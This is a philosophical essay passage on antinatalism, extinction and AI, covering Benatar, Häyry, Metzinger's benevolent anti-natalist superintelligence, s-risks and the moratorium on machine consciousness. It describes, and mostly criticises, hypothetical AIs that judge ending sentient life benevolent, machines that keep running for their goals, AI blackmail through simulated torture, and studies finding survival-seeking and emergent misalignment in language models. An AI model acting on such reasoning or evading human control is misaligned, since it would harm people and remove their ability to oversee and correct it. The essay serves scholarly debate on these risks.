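Benatar responded in *On Being Misinterpreted*. He objects that the press concentrated on antinatalism even though the attacker had also called himself a pro-mortalist, someone in favour of death, and that pro-mortalism is much closer to a justification for killing. Benatar says he has repeatedly opposed violence in pursuit of antinatalism. He adds that some Christians have killed abortion providers and some vegans have turned violent, but that this is no reason to stop defending Christianity or veganism.

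The belief about consent is a reason against such an attack, because someone who thinks it is wrong to impose life on people without their consent should also think it is wrong to injure or kill them without their consent. The attack is not evidence about whether antinatalism or any related view is true, or about how most people who hold these views behave.

### Häyry's two buttons

Antinatalists often discuss extinction by imagining buttons. In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher*, Häyry describes a Big Red Button that would instantly make humanity disappear, or in other versions all sentient life, all life, the planet or the universe. A Big Blue Button, which he takes from Efil Blaise, would permanently remove people's ability to have children. He would probably press the red button, but he would not press the blue one.

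Many people would expect the opposite, since nobody dies when someone presses the blue button. Häyry thinks that antinatalists who prefer it are hesitating unnecessarily, because another generation would suffer for no purpose. He also considers the blue button more realistic, so he gives a practical answer. Benatar's reasons rule out both buttons, because the red one kills people and the blue one takes away their freedom to have children.

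Häyry says that he "cannot tell anyone" he would press the red button, because that might sound like advice and lead somebody to try to build a real device. He thinks such a device would be bound to go wrong and cause needless suffering. Since he says this in a published article, he evidently relies on readers to keep the thought experiment separate from real life. He would like to end all suffering if he could do it that easily, but he can't, and he draws no practical conclusion.

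His other reason for restraint is respect for other beings' own directions in life. He calls this respect dissense and balances it against fellow feeling. Dissense means not imposing his ways of thinking and being on others.

Pressing the red button would impose Häyry's will on everyone, and he admits that he can justify it only "poorly". His excuse is that nobody would be left to complain, but that would also excuse any murder that left nobody to complain, so it cannot be a good excuse. His earlier *Exit Duty Generator* argues that humanity can choose to accept its own suffering, which fits his principle better.

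Häyry also criticises antinatalists who say they want people to stop having children but do not want humanity to end. They rely on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a bad side effect as long as the person does not intend that effect. For example, a rescuer may break someone's arm while pulling them out of a burning house. The rescuer does not intend the break, because if the arm had not broken, they would not break it afterwards. Häyry thinks antinatalists fail this test, because their goal is not met until no more beings who can suffer are being born, and by then extinction is unavoidable.

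That seems too hasty. Häyry himself considers a future in which people have no children but live for an extremely long time, and he accepts it as antinatalist. An antinatalist who would be content with that future does not also want people to die out, and so passes the test. Someone who wants all suffering to end would not be content with it, and extinction is part of their aim.

### The case for cooperation

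Häyry's worry about encouraging dangerous people is one practical reason for restraint. Writers who prioritize reducing suffering give several others, mostly about how to achieve that goal when other people want humanity to continue.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a chance of about 70% that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He nevertheless recommends that people who share his concern let others pursue it in return for stronger safeguards against suffering. He expects somebody to develop the technology anyway, and whoever does to end up with most of the power. In his view, opponents would have only a tiny chance of defeating them completely, and a better chance of getting an appreciable part of what they want by compromising.

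Suppose, for illustration, resistance has a 1% chance of preventing 1,000 units of suffering, and a compromise has a 50% chance of preventing 200. The expected reduction is 10 units from resistance and 100 from the compromise. Even a strict negative utilitarian, who gives no weight to happiness, should therefore choose the compromise, although it leaves most of the suffering in place.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) explains why even groups that consider each other harmful can gain by cooperating. Two clubs promote rival text editors at a university fair. Each can either help organise the fair, which brings each club 10 new members, or improve its own stall, which brings it 15 and its rival none. Each club thinks the other's editor is bad for the world, so it counts one point for every member it gains and subtracts half a point for every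 member its rival gains. The table shows one club's results, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | Rival helps organise | Rival improves its own stall |
|---|---|---|
| Club helps organise | 10 | −2.5 |
| Club improves its own stall | 20 | 7.5 |

Whatever the rival does, the club scores 10 points more by working on its own stall. But if both clubs reason this way, they get 7.5 each, whereas they would get 10 each if both helped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off. If the fair takes place every year, a club that refuses to help can expect the same treatment next time, so cooperation becomes worthwhile. The article recommends helping other groups when this requires little sacrifice, and stopping if they refuse to do the same.

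Tomasik also fears that "suffering reducers" could come to be despised, much as the Unabomber hurt the reputation of other opponents of technology. Most people already care about preventing suffering, but threats against humanity would likely make them suspicious of anyone who talks about it. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, adds that some of the worst future suffering would probably come from conflict and hatred, so an aggressive campaign could help cause the suffering it was meant to prevent. He doesn't think cooperating means giving up one's principles, and he accepts that there can be good reasons to stop cooperating with aggressive people.

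These reasons are strong for people who have to go on living with those they disagree with, but weaker for somebody who could end humanity in one step. Cooperation in repeated games depends on there being another round, and after extinction nobody would be left to retaliate or remember. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers secret cheating and advises people to become someone who really wants to help others with different values. It also suggests that other people's moral beliefs are some evidence about what one would believe after more thought. This reason would apply even to someone who could not be punished, but unlike a right against being killed, it depends on that person having some doubt about negative utilitarianism.

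### Replacement by consent

Suppose nobody kills anyone. Over several centuries, people have fewer children, machines that feel nothing take over the work, and the last humans die in comfortable old age. This avoids the objection to killing and, if everyone really agrees to it, the objection to imposing extinction.

However, humanity could disappear gradually without everyone agreeing to it. Torres points out in a footnote that a population will eventually die out if people keep having too few children to replace themselves, even if many still have some. If each generation were three quarters the size of the one before, 8 billion people would dwindle to zero in about 80 generations. Every couple might have exactly as many children as they wanted, but nobody would have consented to the end of humanity, and most might be horrified by it.

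This matters for Häyry, who treats humanity as a group that can have a will, but less for someone who thinks only individuals can consent. A person who wants humanity to continue has no right to make other people have children, so it is hard to say whom the small families have wronged. Economic pressure would more clearly weaken consent, as with Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, who agree to each step because they could not compete otherwise.

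People would also need to know what they were agreeing to. If someone agrees to make way for machines because she imagines they will enjoy music and fall in love, she has not agreed to be replaced by machines that feel nothing.

Other animals are a harder problem, because they cannot consent to their species dying out. If every human freely chose to have no children, humans would die out but wildlife would remain. Creating a world without experience would then require somebody to kill the remaining animals or stop them from breeding. Häyry is unwilling to impose that on wild animals, and anyone who thinks animals have a right to live would object more strongly. So human consent can justify, at most, replacing humans.

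Even for that part, further-loss theorists would object that something valuable would be gone. Torres reports that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that allowing extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive now. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) examine arguments by Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick that preventing good lives from beginning does not make extinction wrong. Such arguments can show that the last generation would wrong nobody, but they leave open whether the world would be worse, so someone could believe that those people had every right to remain childless and still regard the result as a tragedy.

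How tragic it would be for machines without experience to replace humanity depends partly on what they could carry on. Some further-loss theorists regret that humanity's scientific theories would go unfinished or its paintings would decay, but machines could finish the theories and look after the paintings. Scheffler's list of losses includes singing and dancing, but also intimate friendship and gestures of kindness. The machines could produce beautiful singing, though nobody would hear it in the sense that matters to most music lovers. It is much less clear that they could be friends. And if extinction is bad because happy lives are lost, the machines could not make up for any of that loss.

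## Would a benevolent superintelligence reach the same ranking?

The philosophers who rank these futures are human, so they have a stake in the answer. A wiser judge with no attachment to life might see more clearly whether it would be better for nobody to exist. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines such a judge, a superintelligence that wishes humans well and understands their values better than they do.

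He had considered a simpler version a year earlier, in an essay called *Suffering* (2016), in which engineers made minimising involuntary suffering the highest priority for robots. The robots might then conclude, on purely ethical grounds, that the best way to do this was to end all sentient life. The engineers had made these robots negative utilitarians, whereas the superintelligence of 2017 starts from ordinary human values, including the value of happiness, and reaches a similar conclusion by itself.

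### The argument in steps

1. A superintelligence knows far more than people do and reasons better about morality, and people accept it as an authority on both.
2. It fully respects human interests and the values its makers gave it, including the wish to maximise happiness in all sentient beings.
3. It discovers that conscious lives contain much more suffering and frustration than the creatures living them notice. Biological creatures almost never achieve a positive balance, or even a neutral one.
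4. It discovers that suffering is more than the opposite of happiness. Suffering brings an urgent need for change, together with a feeling of losing control and falling apart.
5. It infers that people implicitly hold a value even higher than happiness, which is to minimise suffering in all sentient creatures.
6. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
7. It concludes that not existing is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings.
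8. It knows that people cannot see this, because evolution has made them cling to existence, and it decides to act benevolently.

Metzinger does not specify what the benevolent act would be. He says antinatalists generally would not demand killing, and he later imagines the machine trying to persuade people to end biological life peacefully. He expects people to declare war on the machine. In a German newspaper version, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), he adds that the machine would foresee this.

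If most lives contain more suffering than happiness, a traditional utilitarian ranks a world without experience above human survival even when weighing suffering and happiness equally. If most lives contain more happiness, the ranking depends on how much more weight suffering gets than happiness. Metzinger leaves this open, asking whether the machine would give suffering absolute or only relative priority, and whether it would consider non-existence the best state or just the lesser evil.

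The argument that relieving suffering has a higher value because it is more urgent is also doubtful. A person with a toothache wants it to stop at once, while a person enjoying a concert feels no urgent need for a better one. This is a good reason to help the person with the toothache first, but it doesn't determine how many enjoyable concerts would make up for one toothache.

The fact that nobody can suffer from not existing also does little to support the machine's conclusion, since nobody can enjoy not existing either. To conclude that not existing is in somebody's interest, the machine must also assume that missing happiness is a loss only if it deprives someone. This assumption is part of Benatar's asymmetry, and people who reject it have no reason to accept it from a machine without further argument.

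### Existence bias

Metzinger thinks our deepest cognitive bias is "existence bias", meaning that people will do almost anything to prolong their own existence. When uncertain, they nearly always aim to stay alive, even if this is irrational, because evolution has built the aim into their nervous systems. He connects this bias with what the Buddha called the craving for existence.

The bias helps Metzinger answer the most natural objection, that most people are glad to be alive and want humanity to continue. If evolution would have given them this attitude whether or not their lives were good, the attitude is poor evidence that their lives are good. Metzinger also mentions a hypothesis, discussed by the Swiss philosopher Bruno Contestabile, that no world has positive total welfare and that people believe otherwise because their will to survive distorts their judgement.

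But wanting to live is different from overrating one's life, since a person could cling to life while accurately reporting that it was miserable. Metzinger has a separate hypothesis, which he admits is speculative, for why people would overlook their own suffering. He calls it narrative self-deception. He suggests that when the present is boring or unpleasant, people think about a longer stretch of time and tell themselves an optimistic story about where their life is going.

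He also describes two small pilot studies with advanced philosophy students in Mainz. In one, the students' phones vibrated at ten random times a day for a week. Each time, they decided whether they would take the moment just before the vibration into an eternal afterlife made up entirely of replayed moments. On average they chose 11.8 moments, or almost 31% of those sampled, though totals ranged from 0 to 36. Since 11.8 is 31% of about 38, the students presumably answered only about half of the 70 signals. In the other study, students decided only whether they would like to relive the moment, and they said yes a little over 28% of the time.

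Metzinger says these data cannot count as significant and that the students were not a representative sample. A more basic problem is that people can decline to relive a moment without thinking it was bad. Few would want to relive waiting for a kettle to boil, for example. The afterlife question encourages people to be even choosier, because the chosen moments would replay in random order forever, and each mildly pleasant moment would take time away from the wonderful ones.

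Many of the students explained their low scores, for instance by saying that most of their moments were neutral. Metzinger suspects them of explaining the result away, but this explanation may be correct. If 31% of a person's moments are good and the rest are neutral, the balance is positive.

### Metzinger's own limits

Metzinger wants to show only that his scenario involves no logical contradiction, so a purely ethical antinatalism could conceivably emerge in a superior machine. He stresses that he is not predicting this, and he does not estimate how likely it is.

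He also denies that there are moral facts for the machine to discover. In his view, a sentence such as "one should always minimise suffering" is neither true nor false. The machine's authority comes from knowing the relevant facts and finding the best way to make people's conflicting moral intuitions consistent.

Finally, Metzinger accepts that the premise about hidden suffering might be false, or that people might make it false. Meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology could make human lives truly worth living. The superintelligence might help by redesigning human brains so that pleasure outweighed pain, or so that people were no longer torn between the two. He calls this Scenario 2.

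If Scenario 2 removed all suffering, a strict negative utilitarian would rank it equal to a non-conscious civilization, and anyone who also valued happiness would rank it higher as long as some joy remained. But Metzinger points out that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a "vegan Buddha", and he thinks even a superintelligence probably could not free them. This limit is surprising for a machine that can redesign human brains, and it matters a great deal to the argument because a machine that could also help the animals could prevent suffering in a way most people would much prefer to extinction.

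### Would the machine switch itself off?

Metzinger remarks that a fully rational superintelligence would not mind ceasing to exist. With no bias towards survival, it would be willing to stop once it had nothing worth continuing for. One might therefore expect it to wait until sentient life had ended and then switch itself off, leaving an empty universe.

But a machine with no bias towards existing may still have reasons to exist. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, gives a definition that makes this clear. Take two states of the world, *s* and *s′*, that differ only in whether the machine is running. Let U be the value the machine places on a state, and G the degree to which that state achieves its goal. The machine is indifferent to its own existence if

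U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

The machine values its continued operation only to the extent that operation serves its goal. Mao notes that such a machine may correctly judge that its goal will go better if it keeps running, and act on that judgment.

If the goal is to minimise suffering, a machine that feels nothing should keep running after sentient life is gone and watch for its return. A machine whose own suffering exceeded the suffering it prevented should shut down or, better, replace itself with one that feels nothing. A machine would have no reason to prefer running or stopping only if it felt nothing and knew that sentient life could never return.

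A superintelligence could rarely be that certain, especially if it cared about suffering on other planets. Like Morioka's antinatalists, who can never stop watching their dead planet, it would have to keep watch. So Metzinger's machine seems more likely to leave behind a guardian than an empty universe, and it would prefer a guardian that could not suffer.

Metzinger had already listed both endings in 2016, among six logical ways to minimise suffering. One is to kill all sentient beings painlessly, and another is to remove conscious experience while leaving physical systems in existence. The second option would produce a "zombie world" without suffering, which would be a non-conscious civilization if its inhabitants still planned and built things. He also thinks a rational artificial agent might be able to register its own failures without suffering from them, but he has long argued for a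 moratorium on creating artificial consciousness because the attempt could go badly wrong.

In the German version, Metzinger suggests that his scenario might solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we find no trace of other advanced civilizations if many probably exist. Compassionate machines may have ended them. But if those machines still cared about suffering everywhere, it is hard to see why none has come to Earth.

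### Who tells the machine what ethics is?

Lukas Gloor thinks there are many reasons to consider reducing suffering more important than creating happiness, and he finds merit in the idea of existence bias. But in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, he objects that the scenario leaves out people's life goals and sources of meaning, and doesn't specify what the machine's makers told it to do.

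Gloor doubts that there is one correct way to teach a machine ethics. The makers would have to decide what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism", which people may define differently. Letting the machine learn from examples would not avoid this, because somebody has to choose and label the examples. The makers would also have to decide which human preferences count. If the machine inferred people's values from their choices, he argues, it could never conclude that those choices were biased. It could instead work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but there are many ways to resolve the conflicts within a single person's mind.

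The earlier example of a future with 140 units of happiness and 90 of suffering shows how much the ranking depends on these decisions, because the facts are the same in every row.

| What the makers tell the machine to follow | Its verdict |
|---|---|
| The choices people actually make | Survival is better, if most people choose to continue |
| Happiness and suffering, counted equally | Survival is better, at +50 |
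| Happiness and suffering, with suffering counted double | A world without experience is better, because survival scores −40 |
| Suffering alone | A world without experience is better, because survival scores −90 |
| What people would want if they were better informed | It depends on how the machine resolves their conflicting wishes |

Gloor considers it an important test whether the machine could persuade people with honest arguments. If it could, they might accept that it had understood their values better than they had. If most people still strongly disagreed, they would have to decide whether to trust their specification of ethics or their own belief that the outcome was unacceptable. Someone who trusted the belief could say that the machine had only worked out the consequences of its makers' choices, without really investigating human values.

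The test alone cannot distinguish a bad specification from human bias, since people would refuse to be persuaded in either case. But Metzinger's denial of moral facts makes his position harder to defend. If there is no moral truth beyond what people value, and people still reject the conclusion after understanding all the arguments, it is unclear what they have got wrong.

Gloor presents the thought experiment as a choice about how much freedom to give the machine. We could let it tell us that our wish to go on existing is a bias, or we could treat that wish as an axiom. He does not conclude that people should rule out the antinatalist answer in advance, since past generations had serious moral blind spots and ours probably has some too. But people would not want an open-ended inquiry to produce "progress" unrelated to anything they cared about.

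His own proposal is to aim for a future with the broadest possible support, comparatively little suffering and safeguards against catastrophic failure. The need for broad support probably rules out universal antinatalism, but Scenario 2 could qualify. Gloor compares people who complain about traces of suffering in a utopia to a spoiled child who gets a new car and dislikes the colour. A strict negative utilitarian would still rank that utopia below a planet of unfeeling machines, but could support it as the best result anyone is likely to achieve.

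### Turning the charge round

Evolution gave people both their love of life and their horror of suffering. Metzinger describes conscious suffering as an extremely efficient invention because it drives organisms forward. An animal that ignores a predator may die, but one that ignores a berry can usually find another. So we should expect bad experiences to feel more urgent than good ones, even if they matter no more. This urgency could be as much a product of natural selection as the will to live, yet the machine treats it as a clue to our highest value.

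The evolutionary argument casts doubt on people's judgements about how much pleasure and pain matter, including the judgement that pain matters more. A pessimist can rightly answer that pain still hurts when it is a false alarm, but pleasure is also just as pleasant whatever its origin.

Pessimism can also seem more clear-sighted than optimism because it is less comforting. In *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, Moynihan argues that Schopenhauer's pessimism is no more realistic than Leibniz's optimism, since both find values in a universe that has none. Metzinger mostly avoids this mistake because he regards evolution as blind to our interests, not hostile to them.

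A more serious difficulty is that existence bias can explain away any disagreement. Caviola's experiments offer one test of the bias, because participants judged imaginary worlds they would never live in. On average, they still thought it better for such a world to exist if about three quarters of its people were happy. A wish to prolong one's own life does not obviously explain that result. Metzinger sometimes defines the bias more broadly, as a tendency to protect "the life process as such", which might explain it. But under that definition, almost any favourable view of life would count as bias, and nobody could offer evidence against the diagnosis.

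The argument from existence bias is therefore a reason to put less trust in our wish to survive, but no reason to believe that survival is worse than a world without experience. To conclude that, the superintelligence would need good evidence about how lives actually go, which the data from the students' phones did not provide.

### What language models answer

No published study seems to have asked language models to rank futures like these four or to work through the standard problems of population ethics. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) comes closest. It tested 15 models on two attitudes associated with utilitarianism: willingness to harm some people for the greater good, and equal concern for everyone's welfare. The models strongly rejected such harm and strongly endorsed equal concern, a combination that matched neither the general public's views nor the moral theories used for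 comparison. A model with these attitudes would presumably condemn Smart's world-exploder, but it could still agree with Benatar that extinction would be better, since he too forbids killing people to bring it about.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The 10% is a probability, so we can't infer from it whether the models think extinction would be bad.

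The AI company Opper has put more direct questions to AI models in informal polls. Asked whether humanity should perish, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, because humanity has intrinsic value and extinction "eliminates all future possibility", which is a further-loss view. Asked in another poll whether procreation is evil, Grok 4.1 Fast also answered no, on the grounds that for most people the pleasures, relationships and achievements of life far outweigh its pains. Metzinger's machine would dispute that most lives have this balance.

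These are single answers from two 2025 models, and a "no" may not mean much. 404 Media describes a study in which four language models were likely to answer "no" whenever researchers asked if they approved of a moral choice. The models also showed a stronger omission bias than humans, which is a tendency to choose harm from inaction over harm from action.

Such models may have picked up something like existence bias as well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models absorb human values as well as knowledge from human text. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed models in a simulated world with sources of energy and did not tell them to survive. All of the models still behaved like creatures trying to survive. Some put their own preservation first, some gave up resources for the group, and others concentrated on reproducing.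 The researchers think the models learned this from human writing. If so, a model's preference for human survival is not the independent opinion that Metzinger's thought experiment calls for.

A gloomy answer would be no more trustworthy. Fortune (2026) reports that models produced uniformly bleak text after researchers showed them images designed to minimise their wellbeing. When the researchers asked one model about the future, it replied only "grim".

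## What if the successors could suffer after all?

The non-conscious civilization contains no suffering by definition, but that doesn't settle whether real AI systems would suffer. Someone who prefers a world without experience to human survival would still have to ask whether the AI systems about to take over feel anything, and scientists have no agreed test for that. This uncertainty is a large part of why writers such as Tomasik and Knutsson do not welcome AI replacement, although their views would favour a civilization guaranteed to be non-conscious. They fear that an actual AI civilization might contain more suffering than Earth ever has.

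Tomasik argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that a rogue AI could raise or lower total suffering. In the popular picture, it would end suffering on Earth, and on any other planet it mined, by killing everything that can feel. But Tomasik says it would also create a great deal of digital life, some of which might matter morally. The effect on total suffering would then depend on what the new minds were like and how many there were.

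### Could the machines do without feeling?

The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that a superintelligence might get rid of consciousness for efficiency. In a 2016 passage that Tomasik quotes, she connects human consciousness with new tasks that need attention. For example, a learner driver concentrates on every turn, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can think about dinner. A superintelligence would have mastered almost everything, so it might have little left to be conscious of.

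Tomasik has some sympathy with this. He considers a paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Once it had built its factories, simple machines could repeat the same steps forever, with few accidents and no hunger or conflict. But a few intelligent robots would have to oversee the factories, and he expects the AI to use at least a few planets' worth of computing power for science, strategy and preparing for aliens. An AI with a more complicated goal might need many more conscious minds.

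In his essay on astronomical suffering, Tomasik also suggests that consciousness helps with planning and with modelling oneself, which would make it fairly common among intelligent civilizations. He admits that he may lack the imagination to picture intelligence without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* more cautiously states that digital minds might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, but that this is controversial among philosophers.

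Even if Schneider is right, her argument may cover most of the machinery but not all of it. A galaxy of unfeeling factories with a few million distressed supervisors would still contain consciousness, and a strict negative utilitarian would rank it below an empty universe. Whether it ranked above human survival would depend on how many supervisors there were and how much they suffered.

### Workers, simulations and hostages

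*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Several of its examples concern minds that a ruling AI creates and uses, and those minds could suffer even if the ruling AI felt nothing.

Some of these minds would be workers. Pain evolved to guide behaviour in a wide variety of animals, so it may be the simplest way to do that. An AI that needed robots or smaller programs to work for it might therefore make them able to feel pain. Sotala and Gloor call such workers suffering subroutines. People have evolved some empathy for one another, which gives them a reason to limit the pain they cause, but an AI with no rivals and no need for cooperation might have no such reason.

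The workers might even get the bad feelings without the good ones. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has suggested that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing or attacking, whereas joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships for later. As Sotala and Gloor point out, an AI that wanted obedient workers might have plenty of use for alarm and little for play. This is speculation based on a hypothesis about humans, but if it came true, traditional utilitarians would also rank the result below an empty universe. Tomasik thinks that sufficiently intelligent robots could feel anguish just from failing in their task, so switching off bodily pain might not be enough to prevent suffering.

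An AI with good intentions could build such workers too. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in settling space means losing 10¹⁴ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that believes in traditional utilitarianism and takes this figure literally. Suppose its quickest design would produce colonization robots that could suffer, and a painless design would take one more day. The AI would launch the robots that could suffer, because waiting a day would lose nearly nine billion billion potential lives.

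Other minds would exist only inside simulations. An AI studying human psychology might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them and then delete them. Bostrom calls this mind crime. An AI estimating how common aliens are might simulate the evolution of life on many planets, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals on each. Tomasik adds that an AI preparing for war might simulate many battles in detail.

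Tomasik doubts that a computer could simulate a whole planet down to its basic physics without being at least as large as the planet. If he is right, smaller computers could only run rough simulations, which would limit how many worlds an AI could copy exactly. But simulated animals might still suffer, because the AI could model the rocks and weather crudely and use most of its computing power on them.

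AI systems in conflict could cause suffering on purpose. If two powerful systems were bargaining and one of them cared about suffering, the other could create minds and threaten to torture them. Sotala and Gloor include this kind of blackmail among their examples. The threat works only against someone who cares, which is troubling for anyone who hopes to protect the future by giving machines compassionate values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide calls deliberate harm of this kind "agential" and suffering that is a by-product of some other project "incidental."

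So much computing power could also produce happiness. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Carl Shulman about civilizations that turn some of their resources into matter designed to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible. Even slightly benevolent civilizations would make more of the pleasurable kind, so total pleasure could exceed total suffering. The argument assumes that pleasure can be as intense as suffering. It might reassure a traditional utilitarian, but not a strict negative utilitarian. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction.

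### How small would the chance have to be?

A small chance can still matter if the suffering would be large enough. Suppose that human survival contains 90 units of suffering, counting animals, and that successors who turned out to be conscious would suffer 9,000 units. If *p* is the chance that they are conscious, replacement lowers expected suffering only if

*p* × 9,000 < 90

so *p* must be below 1%. A strict negative utilitarian who was 95% sure that the machines felt nothing would have to prefer human survival, because the expected suffering under replacement would be 450 units, five times as much.

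The break-even chance depends only on the ratio between the two amounts of suffering. If the successors could suffer a million times as much as humans and animals would, *p* would have to be below one in a million. Tomasik gives a reason to expect a large ratio. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that captured more could run far more minds than Earth has room for.

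Most importantly, this calculation leaves out the possibility that surviving humans will spread suffering themselves, by building the same conscious machines or taking wildlife to other planets. If survival carried a 10% chance of adding 9,000 units in this way, its expected suffering would be 90 + 900 = 990 units, and the break-even chance would rise to 11%. Conscious successors might also be content, and anyone who gives happiness some weight would have to count it on both sides.

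*p* is the chance that anything in the machines' civilization suffers, including the workers and the simulated animals, not just the chance that the leading machines are conscious. Someone could be nearly certain that the AI in charge felt nothing and still put *p* far above 1%.

Knutsson says that extinction through artificial general intelligence (AI with at least human ability across a wide range of tasks) "differs crucially" from other ways humanity might end, because it is more likely to replace humans with vastly more sentient beings beyond Earth. An AI might expand through space to get more resources for its goals, and create those beings as it went. He concludes that bringing about extinction through AI probably would not minimise suffering, so negative utilitarianism would not recommend it.

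He grants that someone might one day be confident enough about an AI's values for the theory to give a different answer. His conclusion offers only weak protection, because it depends on how confident a person is.

### Would it help if humans stayed in control?

Tomasik is not sure that putting compassionate people in charge of AI would help prevent a future full of suffering minds. He lists possible sources of suffering under an uncontrolled AI and under one that follows human values, and gives each a number that he describes as made up.

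| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker programs | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people want for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Exotic physics that enlarges the universe | −100 | −70 |
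| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik expects humans to run gentler experiments than AIs would because humans have more empathy. But he thinks humans are also more sadistic than most AIs would be, and more likely to want large numbers of conscious simulations, a few of which might be horrific. One of his examples is a violent video game in which the monsters really feel pain from the player's sword.

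The sums differ by about 18 units, which means very little because the estimates have what Tomasik calls "huge error bars", and changing one assumption can outweigh the difference many times over. If the uncontrolled AI's goal were to minimise something, such as cancer, Tomasik thinks it might try to shrink the universe instead of enlarging it, which would change −100 to perhaps +50 and bring the sum to −60. His list leaves open which kind of AI would be worse, so someone who cares mainly about suffering cannot assume that human control would be better. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions*, a page now marked as out of date, gave this comparison the highest priority on its list, 10 out of 10.

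The most dangerous AI may be one that almost does what people want. Tomasik imagines designers who ask an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people. To save computing power, the AI leaves out some details of how human minds work, and the simulated people go mad. An AI that cared only about paperclips would rarely produce this result by accident, since paperclips are nothing like people. If humans had full control, they could notice the problem and stop it. The risk is greatest when engineers know enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not enough to correct it.

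*Suffering focused AI safety* (2016), from the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), treated such near misses as a separate type of danger and recommended a "fail-safe" approach. People would identify the futures they least want and try to avoid them, which might be much easier than bringing about one ideal future. In its later guide, the Center says that aligning AI with human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. An obedient AI could run the violent game for its owner, while a disobedient one might ruin everyone's plans without making anything that could suffer.

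### Metzinger's moratorium

One could avoid most of these dangers by never building a machine that can feel. In 2013 Metzinger proposed that nobody should "deliberately create or even risk the emergence of conscious suffering" in artificial agents without good reasons. In 2021 he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that machines could begin to suffer before their makers notice.

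In *AAAI*, Beckers defends a ban with an argument for people who already believe that AI could suffer and could become far more intelligent than humans. If machines can greatly exceed humans in intelligence, Beckers sees no reason why they could not also do so in suffering. A machine may think so fast that a few seconds of a failed experiment would feel to it like years. People can prevent this suffering with certainty by never trying to create a conscious AI.

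An optimist might reply that conscious machines could be as happy as they could be miserable. Beckers answers that avoiding suffering matters more than creating pleasure. Another reply is that every human activity, including having children, risks terrible suffering in the long run. Beckers thinks AI is different, because the only way to be certain of preventing future human suffering would be for people to stop having children, which he assumes is unacceptable.

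A sentience-based antinatalist would object to that last step. If the certainty of preventing suffering is a decisive reason not to create a machine that might suffer, it also seems to be a reason not to create a child who will. Beckers avoids this conclusion by ruling out any strategy that is certain to end humanity, but he gives no argument for that principle. Most readers will accept it anyway, but it means that he assumes humanity should survive, and his case for a ban doesn't support that assumption.

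Someone can therefore support the moratorium without preferring a non-conscious civilization to human survival. A supporter thinks people should avoid building machines that might suffer, and she may be happy to use machines that feel nothing. This preference is only between two kinds of machine and doesn't rank either against human beings. She might want humanity to last for millions of years with unfeeling machines as tools. Since the moratorium would end in 2050, she might even hope for conscious machines later, once engineers had learned how to make them happy.

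If the moratorium succeeded, however, any machines that later replaced humanity would be more likely to feel nothing. A strict negative utilitarian would be relieved by this. For Bostrom, it would remove the one thing that might have made the loss of humanity bearable, that somebody would be there to enjoy what came next.

The moratorium would also be hard to apply. Regulators would need some idea of which research risks creating consciousness, and the moratorium seemed necessary because that knowledge is lacking. Suffering could begin unnoticed in a system that a narrow ban didn't cover, but a ban broad enough to be safe might stop a large part of AI research.

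### What suffering-focused organisations now work on

The Center on Long-Term Risk currently focuses on harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. Its researchers study how language models acquire traits such as spite, sadism and punitiveness. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes one theme of this work as emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

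The Center also wants AI systems to use "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how they bargain that leave every side at least as well off, whatever happens. For example, two AIs might agree in advance that if talks broke down, they would simulate a war between combatants that cannot feel and abide by the result, instead of fighting a real one. Neither would have to give up its goals, and even the loser would avoid the destruction of a real war.

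This differs a lot from Tomasik's early question about whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would be worse. It has a practical advantage, because researchers can test whether a model acts spitefully without first deciding whether any machine is conscious. But it mostly targets deliberate harm and conflict, so it would do less about an indifferent AI whose workers happened to feel pain. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that many intuitive approaches to reducing s-risks can have unintended consequences, so it also works on how to tell whether a measure would reduce them.

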